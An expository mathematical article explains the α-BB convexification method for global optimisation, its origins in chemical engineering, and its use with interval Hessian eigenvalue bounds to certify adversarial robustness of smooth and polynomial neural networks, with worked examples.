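# The α-BB convexification method and its use in neural network verification

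## What the method is for and what it needs

α-BB is a method of global optimisation, the part of mathematics that deals with finding the lowest value a function takes anywhere in a region, as opposed to the lowest value near some starting point. The user supplies a smooth function of many variables and a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The method returns a number that the function provably never falls below inside the box, and it can bring that number closer to the true minimum by cutting the box into smaller pieces. The α is a coefficient in the method's central formula, and BB stands for branch and bound, the cutting procedure. Chemical engineers at Princeton University developed α-BB in the 1990s. In 2022 researchers brought it to neural network verification, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves correctly on every input in some set, including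 inputs that nobody has tried.

### The verification task

Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, used α-BB to rule such changes out for polynomial networks, which multiply layer outputs together and have no activation functions. Their statement of the task applies to any classifier. The network $f$ takes an input $z$ made of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 (pixel brightnesses, say) and returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Take an input $z_0$ that the network correctly assigns to class $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most by which an adversary may change any single pixel. The inputs within the adversary's reach then form a box:

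$$\max\{0,\, z_{0i}-\epsilon\} \;\le\; z_i \;\le\; \min\{1,\, z_{0i}+\epsilon\}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,d.$$

For a rival class $\gamma$, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, and the task is to find its minimum over the box:

$$v^* = \min_z \; g(z), \qquad g(z) = f(z)_t - f(z)_\gamma .$$

If $v^* > 0$, no permitted change makes class $\gamma$ score higher than class $t$. A classifier with ten classes needs nine of these minimisations per image, and robustness holds only if all nine minima are positive.

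The obvious tool is gradient descent, since it is how people minimise almost everything else in machine learning. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent takes repeated small steps the opposite way, and the projected version (PGD) moves any step that leaves the box back to the nearest point inside. A made-up margin with two inputs is enough to show where this goes wrong:

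$$m(x,y) = 1 + 0.3x + xy, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,\; -1 \le y \le 1.$$

At the centre, which represents the original image, the margin is 1 and the classification is correct. The descent starts from $(0.5, -0.5)$ and ends in the corner $(1,-1)$, where the margin is 0.3. This corner is a local minimum because every small move within the box raises the margin. In the opposite corner, $(-1, 1)$, the margin is $-0.3$ and the rival class wins, so the 0.3 found by the descent is not a lower bound on the margin over the box.

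A descent can therefore refute robustness but cannot establish it. If it reaches a point where the margin is zero or less, that point is a counterexample. If it stops at a positive margin, it shows only that the minimum is no higher than that. More starting points make it more likely to find a counterexample if one exists, but they still cannot establish robustness. Androulakis, Maranas and Floudas (1995), in *αBB*, reported that local techniques "cannot consistently locate the global minimum" of general non-convex problems even with many starts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use PGD to look for counterexamples but state that it is not sufficient for verification.

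A verifier can prove robustness by finding a positive lower bound on the margin, which is a number $L > 0$ with $L \le g(z)$ for every $z$ in the box. The margin is then positive everywhere in the box, even if $v^*$ itself is unknown. The verifier can therefore replace the margin with a simpler function that lies below it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for methods that enlarge the set of values a network can produce. The enlarged set may contain values that no real input produces, but it must include every real one. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of attack. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that alter only a limited number of pixels, relies on a lemma that a positive lower bound on the margin against every rival class implies safety.

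A negative lower bound, however, leaves the question open. The network may be vulnerable, or the simpler function may lie too far below the margin. Whether a method of this type is useful depends on how far below the margin that function lies.

### Convexity, the Hessian and its eigenvalues

A function is convex on a box if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is too high. α-BB adds to the margin a quadratic term that is zero at the corners of the box and negative everywhere else in it. The sum is never above the margin, and it is convex if the quadratic is strong enough. Gradient descent can then find the minimum of the sum, which is a lower bound on the margin over the box.

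How strong the quadratic has to be depends on how sharply the margin bends downwards, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records this. For the two-input margin above it is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros on the Hessian's diagonal mean that the surface is straight along the $x$ and $y$ directions, but it curves along the diagonals of the square. With $x = y = s$ the margin becomes $1 + 0.3s + s^2$, which curves upwards, and with $x = s$ and $y = -s$ it becomes $1 + 0.3s - s^2$, which curves downwards, so the surface is a saddle. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along these principal directions, here $+1$ and $-1$, and the smallest eigenvalue is the lowest curvature in any direction. A function with continuous second derivatives is convex on a box exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at any point of the box. The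 saddle is not convex because it has the eigenvalue $-1$, which can't be determined from the diagonal entries alone.

The Hessian is constant in this example, but in a real network it varies with the input, so checking it at a few points is no better than running gradient descent from a few points. The verifier needs a statement about the Hessian that holds over the entire box.

### Intervals, splitting, and two kinds of guarantee

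Interval arithmetic supplies such statements. It replaces each number with a range and each operation with a rule whose output range contains every possible result. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying a range by a negative number multiplies both ends and swaps them. The product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules one operation at a time from the input of a computation to its output. For the two-input margin, $0.3x$ lies between $-0.3$ and $0.3$ and $xy$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the margin lies between $-0.3$ and $2.3$.

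That range happens to be exact. Usually the computed range is too wide, because the rules treat two appearances of the same variable as if they could vary separately. For example, when $x$ is between 0 and 1, both terms of $x^2 - x$ range over $[0,1]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[-1, 1]$, while the true range is $[-0.25, 0]$. Margin bounds are loose for the same reason. The IBP lower bound on a margin is the lowest possible score for the correct class minus the highest possible score for the rival, even if no single image produces both. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found α-BB's bounds much tighter than plain IBP's on polynomial networks, but their verifier still applies the interval rules to the second derivatives to bound how far the Hessian can vary in the box.

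When bounds are too loose, branch and bound splits the box, bounds each part separately, and discards any part that cannot contain what the search is looking for. In general optimisation, it discards a part if its lower bound exceeds the best value found elsewhere; in verification, a positive lower bound is enough. In the two-input example, cutting the square at $x = 0$ leaves a right half where interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of exactly 0, which is inconclusive. Cutting that half again at $x = 0.5$ gives lower bounds of 0.5 and 0.15, so the whole right half is safe. On the left half, a local search finds $(-1,1)$, where the margin is negative, so the classifier is not robust on the full square.

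A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one settles every case given enough time. Valid lower bounds are sufficient for soundness. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, for another family of bounds, that splitting recovers completeness because the verifier either certifies every part or finds a counterexample in one of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define completeness more weakly, as the guarantee that every falsification is correct. They acknowledge that even a bare search for adversarial examples is complete under this definition. They also note that the literature usually reserves the word for methods that find the exact global minimum, which is much closer to settling every case.

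The time required is a serious limitation, because deciding robustness is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common activation function. Every known algorithm for this problem takes exponential time in the worst case. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the search tree from repeated splitting as exponentially increasing in size, which is why verifiers do so much computation to tighten bounds before splitting again.

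### Why the second derivatives must be continuous

α-BB needs the margin to have continuous second derivatives throughout the box. Existence is required because the method reads curvature off the Hessian. Continuity is what guarantees a finite answer: a continuous function on a closed, bounded box has a lowest value, so the smallest eigenvalue cannot run off to minus infinity and some finite α is always large enough. Polynomial networks meet the condition, since their outputs are polynomials in the input. So do networks with smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid.

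ReLU networks do not. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and its graph has a kink at zero. It is tempting to ignore the kinks, since a randomly chosen input will almost never land on one. The function $-|x|$ shows why this fails. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

$$-|x| = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The function $-|x|$ has slope $+1$ to the left of zero and $-1$ to the right, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. A program that evaluates second derivatives and skips the kink would find no negative curvature, set α to zero, and treat the function as already convex. But it is not convex, because the line segment joining its points at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ has height $-1$, and the graph lies above that segment at $x=0$, where its height is 0.

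Treating a nonconvex function as convex can produce a false certificate. Suppose the margin is $1.5 - |x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 2. A descent from $x = -0.5$ moves left and stops at $x = -1$, where the margin is 0.5. A program that assumes the function is convex will report 0.5 as the global minimum and certify the network, even though the margin is $-0.5$ at $x = 2$.

Adding a quadratic with a larger α does not make $-|x|$ convex either. The slope of $-|x|$ drops abruptly by 2 at the kink, whereas the slope of a quadratic changes gradually, so their sum still has a drop of 2 there for any α. All the downward curvature of $-|x|$ is at that one point, where it is infinite.

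Verifiers for ReLU networks exploit the fact that ReLU is piecewise linear. In the standard approach, described in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the verifier encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and, when necessary, splits the problem by fixing a neuron as active or inactive. (The adjustable slope of the lower line is also written α, but it is unrelated to the α of α-BB.) Once the verifier has fixed every neuron, the network is linear. A tanh has no linear pieces to split into. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) argues that tools tailored to ReLU are inapplicable, or at least inefficient, for such activations, and describes the literature as "heavily skewed" towards ReLU. Methods based on second derivatives are therefore useful for networks that the mainstream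 tools handle poorly. Work on these methods continues. For instance, *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds how fast the Hessian of a smooth network can change.

### Where the method comes from

The quadratic term is older than the name α-BB and goes back to two studies of the shapes that atoms and molecules settle into. In *A global optimization approach for Lennard-Jones microclusters*, Maranas and Floudas (1992) looked for the lowest-energy arrangement of small clusters of atoms. The energy of such a cluster has many local minima. They rewrote the energy as a difference of two convex functions, found the global minimum for clusters of up to seven atoms, and gave tight lower and upper bounds for clusters of 8 to 24. In 1994 they studied small molecules, using the angles of rotation about chemical bonds as variables and a new way of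 constructing convex lower bounding functions for the energy.

Androulakis and colleagues credit the 1994 work with motivating their own lower bound. Their 1995 paper introduced the name α-BB and extended the approach to a very general class of problems with non-convex objectives and constraints. They wanted a guarantee of reaching the global minimum to within a chosen tolerance in a finite number of steps, and pointed out that stochastic methods such as simulated annealing offer a comparable guarantee only in the limit of infinite time. They also stated how large α must be in terms of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian over the box, but they only briefly discussed how to obtain that eigenvalue, suggesting either a further optimisation problem or an estimate from matrix theory.

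This gap mattered because if α is based on an underestimate of the downward curvature, the resulting function may not be convex and the bound may be false. Adjiman and Floudas closed the gap in 1996 by computing α rigorously from interval Hessians. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite that paper for the whole convexification, although the quadratic term comes from Maranas and Floudas. A two-part paper gave the full treatment in 1998. The first part, by Adjiman, Dallwig, Floudas and Neumaier, covers the theory. The second part covers the implementation and its performance on chemical engineering problems, including the design of reactor networks, heat exchanger networks and batch processes with uncertain conditions.

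Robustness verification is easier than those problems in that its only constraints are the sides of the box and only the sign of the minimum matters. It is difficult because there are many variables, since each pixel of an image is a variable.

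## Building the convex lower bound

α-BB handles a function of many variables by adding one parabola per variable. Let $f$ be a function with continuous second derivatives on the box $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, for $i = 1,\dots,d$. In verification, $f$ is the margin and the box holds the images within the adversary's reach. The underestimator, which comes from Maranas and Floudas (1994), in *Global minimum potential energy conformations of small molecules*, is

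$$L(x) = f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\,(x_i - l_i)(x_i - u_i), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

The shift parameters $\alpha_i$ may all be equal (a uniform shift) or differ from variable to variable (a non-uniform shift).

The plus sign can be confusing, because the method needs a function that lies below $f$. Inside the box $x_i - l_i$ is never negative and $x_i - u_i$ is never positive, so their product is zero or less, and adding it lowers the function. Reversing the second factor gives the same thing as a subtraction:

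$$L(x) = f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\,(x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i).$$

Androulakis and colleagues write the product as $(l_i - x_i)(u_i - x_i)$ with a plus sign in front, which is equivalent to adding $(x_i - l_i)(x_i - u_i)$ because both factors change sign. The form $(x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i)$ needs a minus sign, since adding it gives a function that lies above $f$. A quick check is to evaluate the quadratic term at the centre of the box, where it must not be positive.

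### Proofs of the main properties

$L$ never exceeds $f$ in the box, because every term added to $f$ is zero or negative there. At a corner each $x_i$ equals either $l_i$ or $u_i$, so every product has a zero factor and $L = f$.

For convexity, expand one of the products:

$$(x_i - l_i)(x_i - u_i) = x_i^2 - (l_i + u_i)\,x_i + l_i u_i .$$

Its second derivative is 2 everywhere, and no term mixes two variables. The quadratic therefore changes only the diagonal of the Hessian:

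$$\nabla^2 L(x) = \nabla^2 f(x) + 2\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d).$$

With a uniform shift this adds $2\alpha$ to every eigenvalue. $L$ is then convex on the box if the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of $f$, plus $2\alpha$, is nowhere negative, which gives the condition

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \max\left\{0,\; -\tfrac12 \min_{l \le x \le u} \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 f(x)\big)\right\}.$$

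With a non-uniform shift, it is enough for every $\alpha_i$ to meet the same condition, though smaller values sometimes work too. For now, we assume the smallest eigenvalue over the whole box is known. Finding a guaranteed bound on it is a separate problem.

If $f$ is already convex, α can be zero, which makes $L$ equal to $f$ and the bound exact. Adjiman and Papamichail (2003), in *Deterministic Global Optimization Algorithm and Nonlinear Dynamics*, report an example from optimal control. Using only constant bounds on the solution of a differential equation, their algorithm needed 302 iterations and 317 seconds to come within 1% of the optimum. When they added α-based bounds, the algorithm identified the problem as convex at the start and finished in 8 seconds without splitting the domain.

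The distance between $f$ and $L$ follows from completing the square:

$$(x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i) = \left(\frac{u_i - l_i}{2}\right)^2 - \left(x_i - \frac{l_i + u_i}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is largest when $x_i$ is halfway between its limits. All the variables can be at their midpoints together, so the maximum gap occurs at the centre of the box:

$$G = \max_{l \le x \le u}\,\big(f(x) - L(x)\big) = \tfrac14 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\,(u_i - l_i)^2 .$$

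This formula depends on $f$ only through α. As *A Modification Piecewise Convexification Method for Box-Constrained Non-Convex Optimization Programs* (2022) points out, the gap depends only on α and the box, so a verifier can compute it before minimising anything. If an adversary may change each of an image's $d$ pixels by at most $\epsilon$, the sides of the box are at most $2\epsilon$ long, and with a uniform shift $G$ is at most $\alpha d \epsilon^2$. For 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this bound is $1.96\alpha$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the bound by four, or by more if the smaller box also permits a smaller α.

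This quadratic dependence on the width of the box is the best that convex underestimators can achieve for general smooth functions, according to results summarised in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* (Kumar and Bajaj, 2026). The paper's own underestimator has a gap that shrinks with the cube of the width, and on 130 test problems it needed fewer subproblems and less computing time than α-BB. However, it is not convex. Its cubic term makes it concave along each coordinate direction, so its minimum is at a corner of the box, and finding it means evaluating all $2^d$ corners of a $d$-dimensional box. This is manageable for a few variables but impractical for an image with 784 pixels, where a convex function is still practical to minimise.

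### Why the minimum of L bounds the minimum of f

Let $x_L$ be a point in the box where $L$ is lowest, and $x^*$ a point where $f$ is lowest. Then

$$L(x_L) \;\le\; L(x^*) \;\le\; f(x^*).$$

The left inequality holds because $x_L$ minimizes $L$ over the box, and the right one holds because $L$ never exceeds $f$. So the minimum of $L$ is a lower bound on the global minimum of $f$, even if $x_L$ and $x^*$ are far apart.

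The gap formula also limits how bad the bound can be. Since $L(x_L)$ is at least $f(x_L) - G$, and $f(x_L)$ is at least $f(x^*)$,

$$f(x^*) - G \;\le\; L(x_L) \;\le\; f(x^*).$$

If the true minimum margin is larger than $G$, the bound is positive and the verifier can certify the image against that rival class without splitting the box. If the bound is negative, the verifier can still evaluate the true margin at $x_L$, and if that margin is zero or less, $x_L$ is a counterexample.

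These inequalities hold for any $\alpha_i \ge 0$, whether or not $L$ is convex, provided that $x_L$ is the lowest point of $L$. Convexity makes it possible to find that point. Abad Rocamora and colleagues run projected gradient descent on the convexified margin, where it converges to the global minimum. If α is too small, $L$ still lies below $f$, but it may have several local minima. The descent may then stop at a local minimum above the global one, and the value it returns may not be a lower bound on $f$.

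Overestimating the downward curvature of $f$ makes α larger than necessary. $L$ is then still convex and still lies below $f$, but it is a looser bound. With a uniform shift, doubling α doubles the distance between $f$ and $L$ at every point of the box, and the minimum of $L$ either falls or stays the same. Androulakis and colleagues note that smaller values of α mean fewer iterations, so they give each variable, term and constraint its own parameter.

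The two-input margin from the previous section, $m(x,y) = 1 + 0.3x + xy$ on the square from $-1$ to 1, shows the construction at its best. Its smallest eigenvalue is $-1$, so $\alpha = \tfrac12$ is enough, and

$$L(x,y) = 1 + 0.3x + xy + \tfrac12(x^2 - 1) + \tfrac12(y^2 - 1) = 0.3x + \tfrac12(x+y)^2 .$$

Descent on the margin could end in the corner $(1,-1)$ with the misleading value 0.3. Descent on $L$ reaches the corner $(-1,1)$, where $L = -0.3$. This equals the true minimum of the margin because the gap is zero at the corners, although it reaches 1 elsewhere. The margin is therefore negative at $(-1,1)$, so descent on $L$ also finds a counterexample.

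### A worked example with one variable

The function $f(x) = x^4 - 2x^2$ on $[-2, 2]$ is much less favourable. Its graph is W-shaped, with a minimum of $-1$ at $x = \pm 1$ and a local maximum of $0$ at $x = 0$.

With one variable the Hessian is just the second derivative, $f''(x) = 12x^2 - 4$. It is lowest at $x = 0$, where it equals $-4$. The condition on α gives

$$\alpha = -\tfrac12 \times (-4) = 2,$$

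and the underestimator is

$$L(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 2(x + 2)(x - 2) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 2x^2 - 8 = x^4 - 8 .$$

The second derivative of $L$ is $12x^2$, which is never negative, so $L$ is convex. $L$ and the original function both equal 8 at the ends of the interval. The minimum of $L$ is $-8$, at $x = 0$, and this is the lower bound.

The gap formula gives $\tfrac14 \times 2 \times 4^2 = 8$, which agrees with the direct calculation at the centre, $f(0) - L(0) = 0 - (-8) = 8$. At the two true minima, the gap is $f(\pm 1) - L(\pm 1) = -1 - (-7) = 6$.

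A bound of $-8$ on a minimum of $-1$ is valid but loose. Interval arithmetic gives the same bound if it treats even powers as non-negative, since $x^4$ is at least 0 and $-2x^2$ is at least $-8$. The α-BB bound is loose because α has to cancel the downward curvature at $x = 0$, and the formula adds the same upward curvature across the entire interval, including near the ends, where $f''$ is as high as 44 and $f$ is already convex. $L$ is also lowest at the centre, where the gap between $L$ and $f$ is widest. Narrower intervals shrink this gap through their smaller width and, where the curvature is more favourable, a smaller α.

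A larger $\alpha$ than necessary, such as $\alpha = 3$, would give the underestimator $x^4 + x^2 - 12$ and lower the bound to $-12$. With $\alpha = 1$, the underestimator would be $x^4 - x^2 - 4$, which has two minima of $-4.25$. This bound is valid and tighter than $-8$, but the two minima are equal only because this function is symmetric. Without convexity, a minimum found by descent may not be the global one, so the resulting bound might not be valid.

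### Splitting the function into terms first

A single quadratic for the whole function ignores everything about it except its worst curvature. The 1998 paper by Adjiman, Dallwig, Floudas and Neumaier advises splitting the function into terms first, using special bounds for the terms that have them and keeping the quadratic for the rest. Adjiman and Papamichail give the decomposition in a compact form:

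$$f = (\text{convex terms}) + (\text{products } b\,xy) + (\text{concave terms in one variable}) + (\text{other terms}).$$

The method leaves convex terms unchanged and replaces each remaining term with a convex underestimator. The resulting sum is a convex underestimator of $f$, because adding convex functions preserves convexity and adding inequalities preserves their direction.

The ideal replacement for a term is its convex envelope, the highest convex function that lies below it on the box. Kumar and Bajaj list the few classes of functions that have explicit envelopes, including products of two, three or more variables and odd powers of a single variable. The quadratic term is used for functions outside these classes. In 1995 the α-BB program treated only products of two variables as a special case, and Androulakis and colleagues were working on adding others, including concave functions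 of one variable.

For a concave function of one variable, the convex envelope is the straight line between its two endpoints. In the quartic example, $x^4$ is convex and $-2x^2$ is concave. The line joining the ends of $-2x^2$ on $[-2,2]$ is the constant $-8$, so the term-by-term bound is $x^4 - 8$. Adding a quadratic gave the same bound because the concave term is itself quadratic, so the added parabola cancels it up to a constant. For other concave functions, the line gives a tighter bound. On $[0,2]$, the second derivative of $-x^3$ is as low as $-12$, so the quadratic method needs $\alpha = 6$ and its bound is up to 6 below the function, while the line $-4x$ is at most about 3.1 below it.

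The bounds for products go back to McCormick (1976), in *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*. They follow from the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. Suppose $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Then

$$(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (u_x - x)(u_y - y) \ge 0 .$$

Multiplying out and moving $xy$ to one side gives two planes that lie below the product, and at each point the higher of the two is the better bound:

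$$xy \;\ge\; \max\big\{\, l_x y + l_y x - l_x l_y,\;\; u_x y + u_y x - u_x u_y \,\big\}.$$

This maximum is the convex envelope of $xy$ on the rectangle. A product with a negative coefficient needs an upper bound on $xy$. The same argument gives two planes above $xy$ when one factor comes from a lower bound and the other from an upper bound, as in $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$. These planes are still commonly used. For example, *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds them into a global solver that takes its bounding method from neural network verification.

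McCormick's bound is exact on all four edges of the rectangle, whereas the quadratic is exact only at the corners. Androulakis and colleagues show that the maximum gap between $xy$ and McCormick's bound occurs at the centre and equals a quarter of the rectangle's area. A short argument gives the same result. The gap at any point is the smaller of $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ and $(u_x-x)(u_y-y)$. The product of these two numbers is $(x-l_x)(u_x-x)(y-l_y)(u_y-y)$, which is at most the square of a quarter of the area, so the smaller number cannot exceed a quarter of the area. At the centre, both numbers equal a quarter of the area.

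The quadratic with a uniform shift needs $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for the product $xy$, and its maximum gap is

$$\frac{(u_x - l_x)^2 + (u_y - l_y)^2}{8}.$$

The quadratic's maximum gap equals a quarter of the area when the rectangle is a square and exceeds it otherwise. On a rectangle 4 units by 1, McCormick's maximum gap is 1 and the quadratic's is 2.125. Even on a square, McCormick's bound is tighter at most points. For example, with both variables between $-1$ and 1, the product at $(0.5, 0.5)$ is 0.25, McCormick's bound is 0, and the quadratic's is $-0.5$.

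Splitting a function into terms can also make the bound worse, because one term's convexity can no longer offset another's negative curvature. The function $x^2 + xy + y^2$ is convex, with Hessian eigenvalues 1 and 3, so α-BB applied to the whole function uses $\alpha = 0$ and finds the exact minimum, 0. Bounding $xy$ separately on the square $[-1, 1]^2$ gives a lower bound of only $-1$. Splitting works best when few terms lack special structure and the convex terms do little to offset the negative curvature of the others.

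Polynomial networks are far from that situation. Their margins consist entirely of products, and an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of different pixels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that the number of coefficients in a general polynomial grows exponentially with its degree. Their verifier applies the quadratic to the whole margin. This keeps any cancellation between the products, and the quality of the bound then depends on how accurately the verifier can estimate the smallest eigenvalue of one large Hessian.

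## Choosing one shift from the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue

Write $\lambda^*$ for the smallest eigenvalue that the Hessian of $f$ takes anywhere in the box:

$$\lambda^* = \min_{l \le x \le u} \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 f(x)\big).$$

A uniform shift gives a valid convex underestimator exactly when

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \max\left\{0,\; -\tfrac12 \lambda^*\right\}.$$

The condition is sufficient because the shift adds $2\alpha$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. It is also necessary. If $2\alpha < -\lambda^*$, then at the point where the Hessian has the eigenvalue $\lambda^*$, the curvature of $L$ along the matching eigenvector is $\lambda^* + 2\alpha < 0$. If that point lies on the boundary of the box, the curvature is also negative at a nearby interior point, because the second derivatives are continuous. On a short segment along the eigenvector there, $L$ rises above its chord, so it is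 not convex. The condition includes the zero because $f$ may already be convex, in which case a negative $\alpha$ would lift $L$ above $f$.

When $\lambda^*$ is unknown, a verifier can use any lower bound on it. For each unit the bound lies below $\lambda^*$, α increases by $\tfrac12$ and the maximum gap increases by an eighth of the sum of the squared side lengths.

### Why the exact eigenvalue is out of reach

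Finding $\lambda^*$ means minimising $\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2 f(x))$ over the same box, and this function is usually non-convex too. A descent method may stop at a local minimum above $\lambda^*$, which can make α too small. The function also has kinks where two eigenvalues cross. The problem is easy only in simple cases, such as when $f$ is quadratic, because its Hessian is then constant and one eigenvalue calculation is enough. If $f$ is a cubic polynomial, the entries of the Hessian are linear in $x$, so the smallest eigenvalue is a concave function of $x$. Its minimum is then at a corner of the box, but an $n$-dimensional box has $2^n$ corners.

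Interval Hessians make the problem tractable. Automatic differentiation breaks $f$ into elementary operations, such as sums, products and exponentials, and applies the chain rule to each in turn. Doing this with intervals instead of numbers gives an interval $[\underline h_{ij}, \overline h_{ij}]$ for every entry of the Hessian. According to *Efficient computation of spectral bounds for Hessian matrices on hyperrectangles* (Schulze Darup, Kastsian and colleagues, 2014), this takes on the order of $n^2$ times as much computation as evaluating $f$ once, where $n$ is the number of variables, or on the order of $n$ times as much if the program works backwards from the output.

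The interval Hessian contains the Hessian at every point in the box, so the smallest eigenvalue among all the matrices it contains is at most $\lambda^*$. It can be far below $\lambda^*$ because the intervals may be wider than the true ranges of the entries, and because the interval Hessian also contains combinations of entries that no single $x$ produces.

Even when the intervals are known, finding the smallest eigenvalue exactly is hard. Nemirovskii proved in 1993 that checking whether every matrix in an interval matrix has only non-negative eigenvalues is co-NP-hard. A method must therefore either use a looser bound or take exponential time in the worst case, unless P = NP.

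### An example with two variables

The 1998 paper by Adjiman, Dallwig, Floudas and Neumaier compares its methods on

$$f(x,y) = \cos x \,\sin y - \frac{x}{y^2+1}, \qquad -1 \le x \le 2,\quad -1 \le y \le 1.$$

The second derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2} = -\cos x \sin y, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y} = -\sin x \cos y + \frac{2y}{(y^2+1)^2},$$

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2} = -\cos x \sin y + \frac{2x(y^2+1)^2 - 8xy^2(y^2+1)}{(y^2+1)^4}.$$

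The last fraction is what the quotient rule produces before any simplification. Interval arithmetic turns these formulas into

$$[H] = \begin{pmatrix} [-0.84,\; 0.84] & [-3.00,\; 2.84] \\ [-3.00,\; 2.84] & [-40.84,\; 32.84] \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true smallest eigenvalue is about $-2.393$, near $(-1, 0.1)$, so the exact α is 1.1967. The box has sides 3 and 2, so the maximum gap is $\tfrac14(9+4)\alpha = 3.25\alpha$, or 3.89 for the exact α.

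### Bounding the eigenvalues of an interval matrix

The cheapest method extends a theorem that Gerschgorin published in 1931. Take an eigenvector $v$ of an ordinary symmetric matrix $H$ and scale it so that its largest component in absolute value, say the $i$-th, equals 1. Row $i$ of the equation $Hv = \lambda v$ then reads $\lambda = h_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ij}v_j$. No $v_j$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so $\lambda$ is at least $h_{ii}$ minus the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. For an interval matrix, the worst case in each row gives

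$$\lambda_{\min} \;\ge\; \min_i \Big( \underline h_{ii} - \sum_{j\ne i} \max\{|\underline h_{ij}|,\, |\overline h_{ij}|\} \Big).$$

In the example, the second row gives $-40.84 - 3.00 = -43.84$, so $\alpha = 21.93$ after rounding up. The program reads each entry once, so it takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. The method ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries, which can loosen the bound a great deal in a large matrix. If the diagonal is zero and every other entry is exactly 1, the smallest eigenvalue is $-1$ whatever the size of the matrix, but Gerschgorin's bound is $-(n-1)$, or $-783$ for an image with 784 pixels.

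The E-matrix method starts from the midpoint matrix $\tilde H$, whose entries are the centres of the intervals, and the radius matrix $\Delta$, whose entries are half their widths. For any symmetric matrix $E$,

$$\lambda_{\min} \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(\tilde H + E) - \rho(\Delta + |E|),$$

where $|E|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $E$, and $\rho$ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. To see why, write a matrix from the interval as $\tilde H + E$ plus a remainder. The entries of the remainder are at most those of $\Delta + |E|$ in absolute value, and a matrix with entries of this size cannot have a larger spectral radius. Adding the remainder therefore lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most $\rho(\Delta+|E|)$. The work consists of two ordinary eigenvalue calculations, of order $n^3$. With $E = 0$ the example gives $-4.00 - 37.08 = -41.08$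 and $\alpha = 20.54$. A poor choice of $E$ can be costly, however. Setting $E$ to the diagonal of $\Delta$ raises α to 36.48.

Mori and Kokame's method also costs order $n^3$, but it measures from the matrix of lower ends $\underline H$ instead of the midpoint:

$$\lambda_{\min} \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(\underline H) - \rho(\overline H - \underline H).$$

The bound is valid for much the same reason, but it subtracts an allowance for the full width of the intervals, while the E-matrix method with $E=0$ subtracts one for half the width. In the example, $\underline H$ has the eigenvalue $-41.07$ even before the subtraction. The 1998 paper reports $\alpha = 65.57$ for this method, while the formula gives 57.61 for the interval Hessian above. With either value, the bound is by far the loosest of those compared here.

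The lower bounding Hessian replaces the interval matrix with one real matrix, $L_H$. It has the midpoints off the diagonal, and on the diagonal it has the lower ends reduced by the radii of the other entries in the row:

$$(L_H)_{ij} = \frac{\underline h_{ij} + \overline h_{ij}}{2} \;\; (i \ne j), \qquad (L_H)_{ii} = \underline h_{ii} - \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\overline h_{ij} - \underline h_{ij}}{2}.$$

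Let $H$ be any matrix in the interval Hessian and consider the difference $H - L_H$. Off the diagonal, its entries are no larger in absolute value than the radii. On the diagonal, each entry is at least the sum of the radii in its row. By Gerschgorin's theorem the difference has no negative eigenvalue, so for every unit vector $v$,

$$v^{\top} H v \;\ge\; v^{\top} L_H v \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(L_H).$$

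The smallest eigenvalue of $L_H$ is therefore a lower bound on the eigenvalues of every matrix in the interval Hessian, and computing it takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. The idea comes from Stephens (1997).

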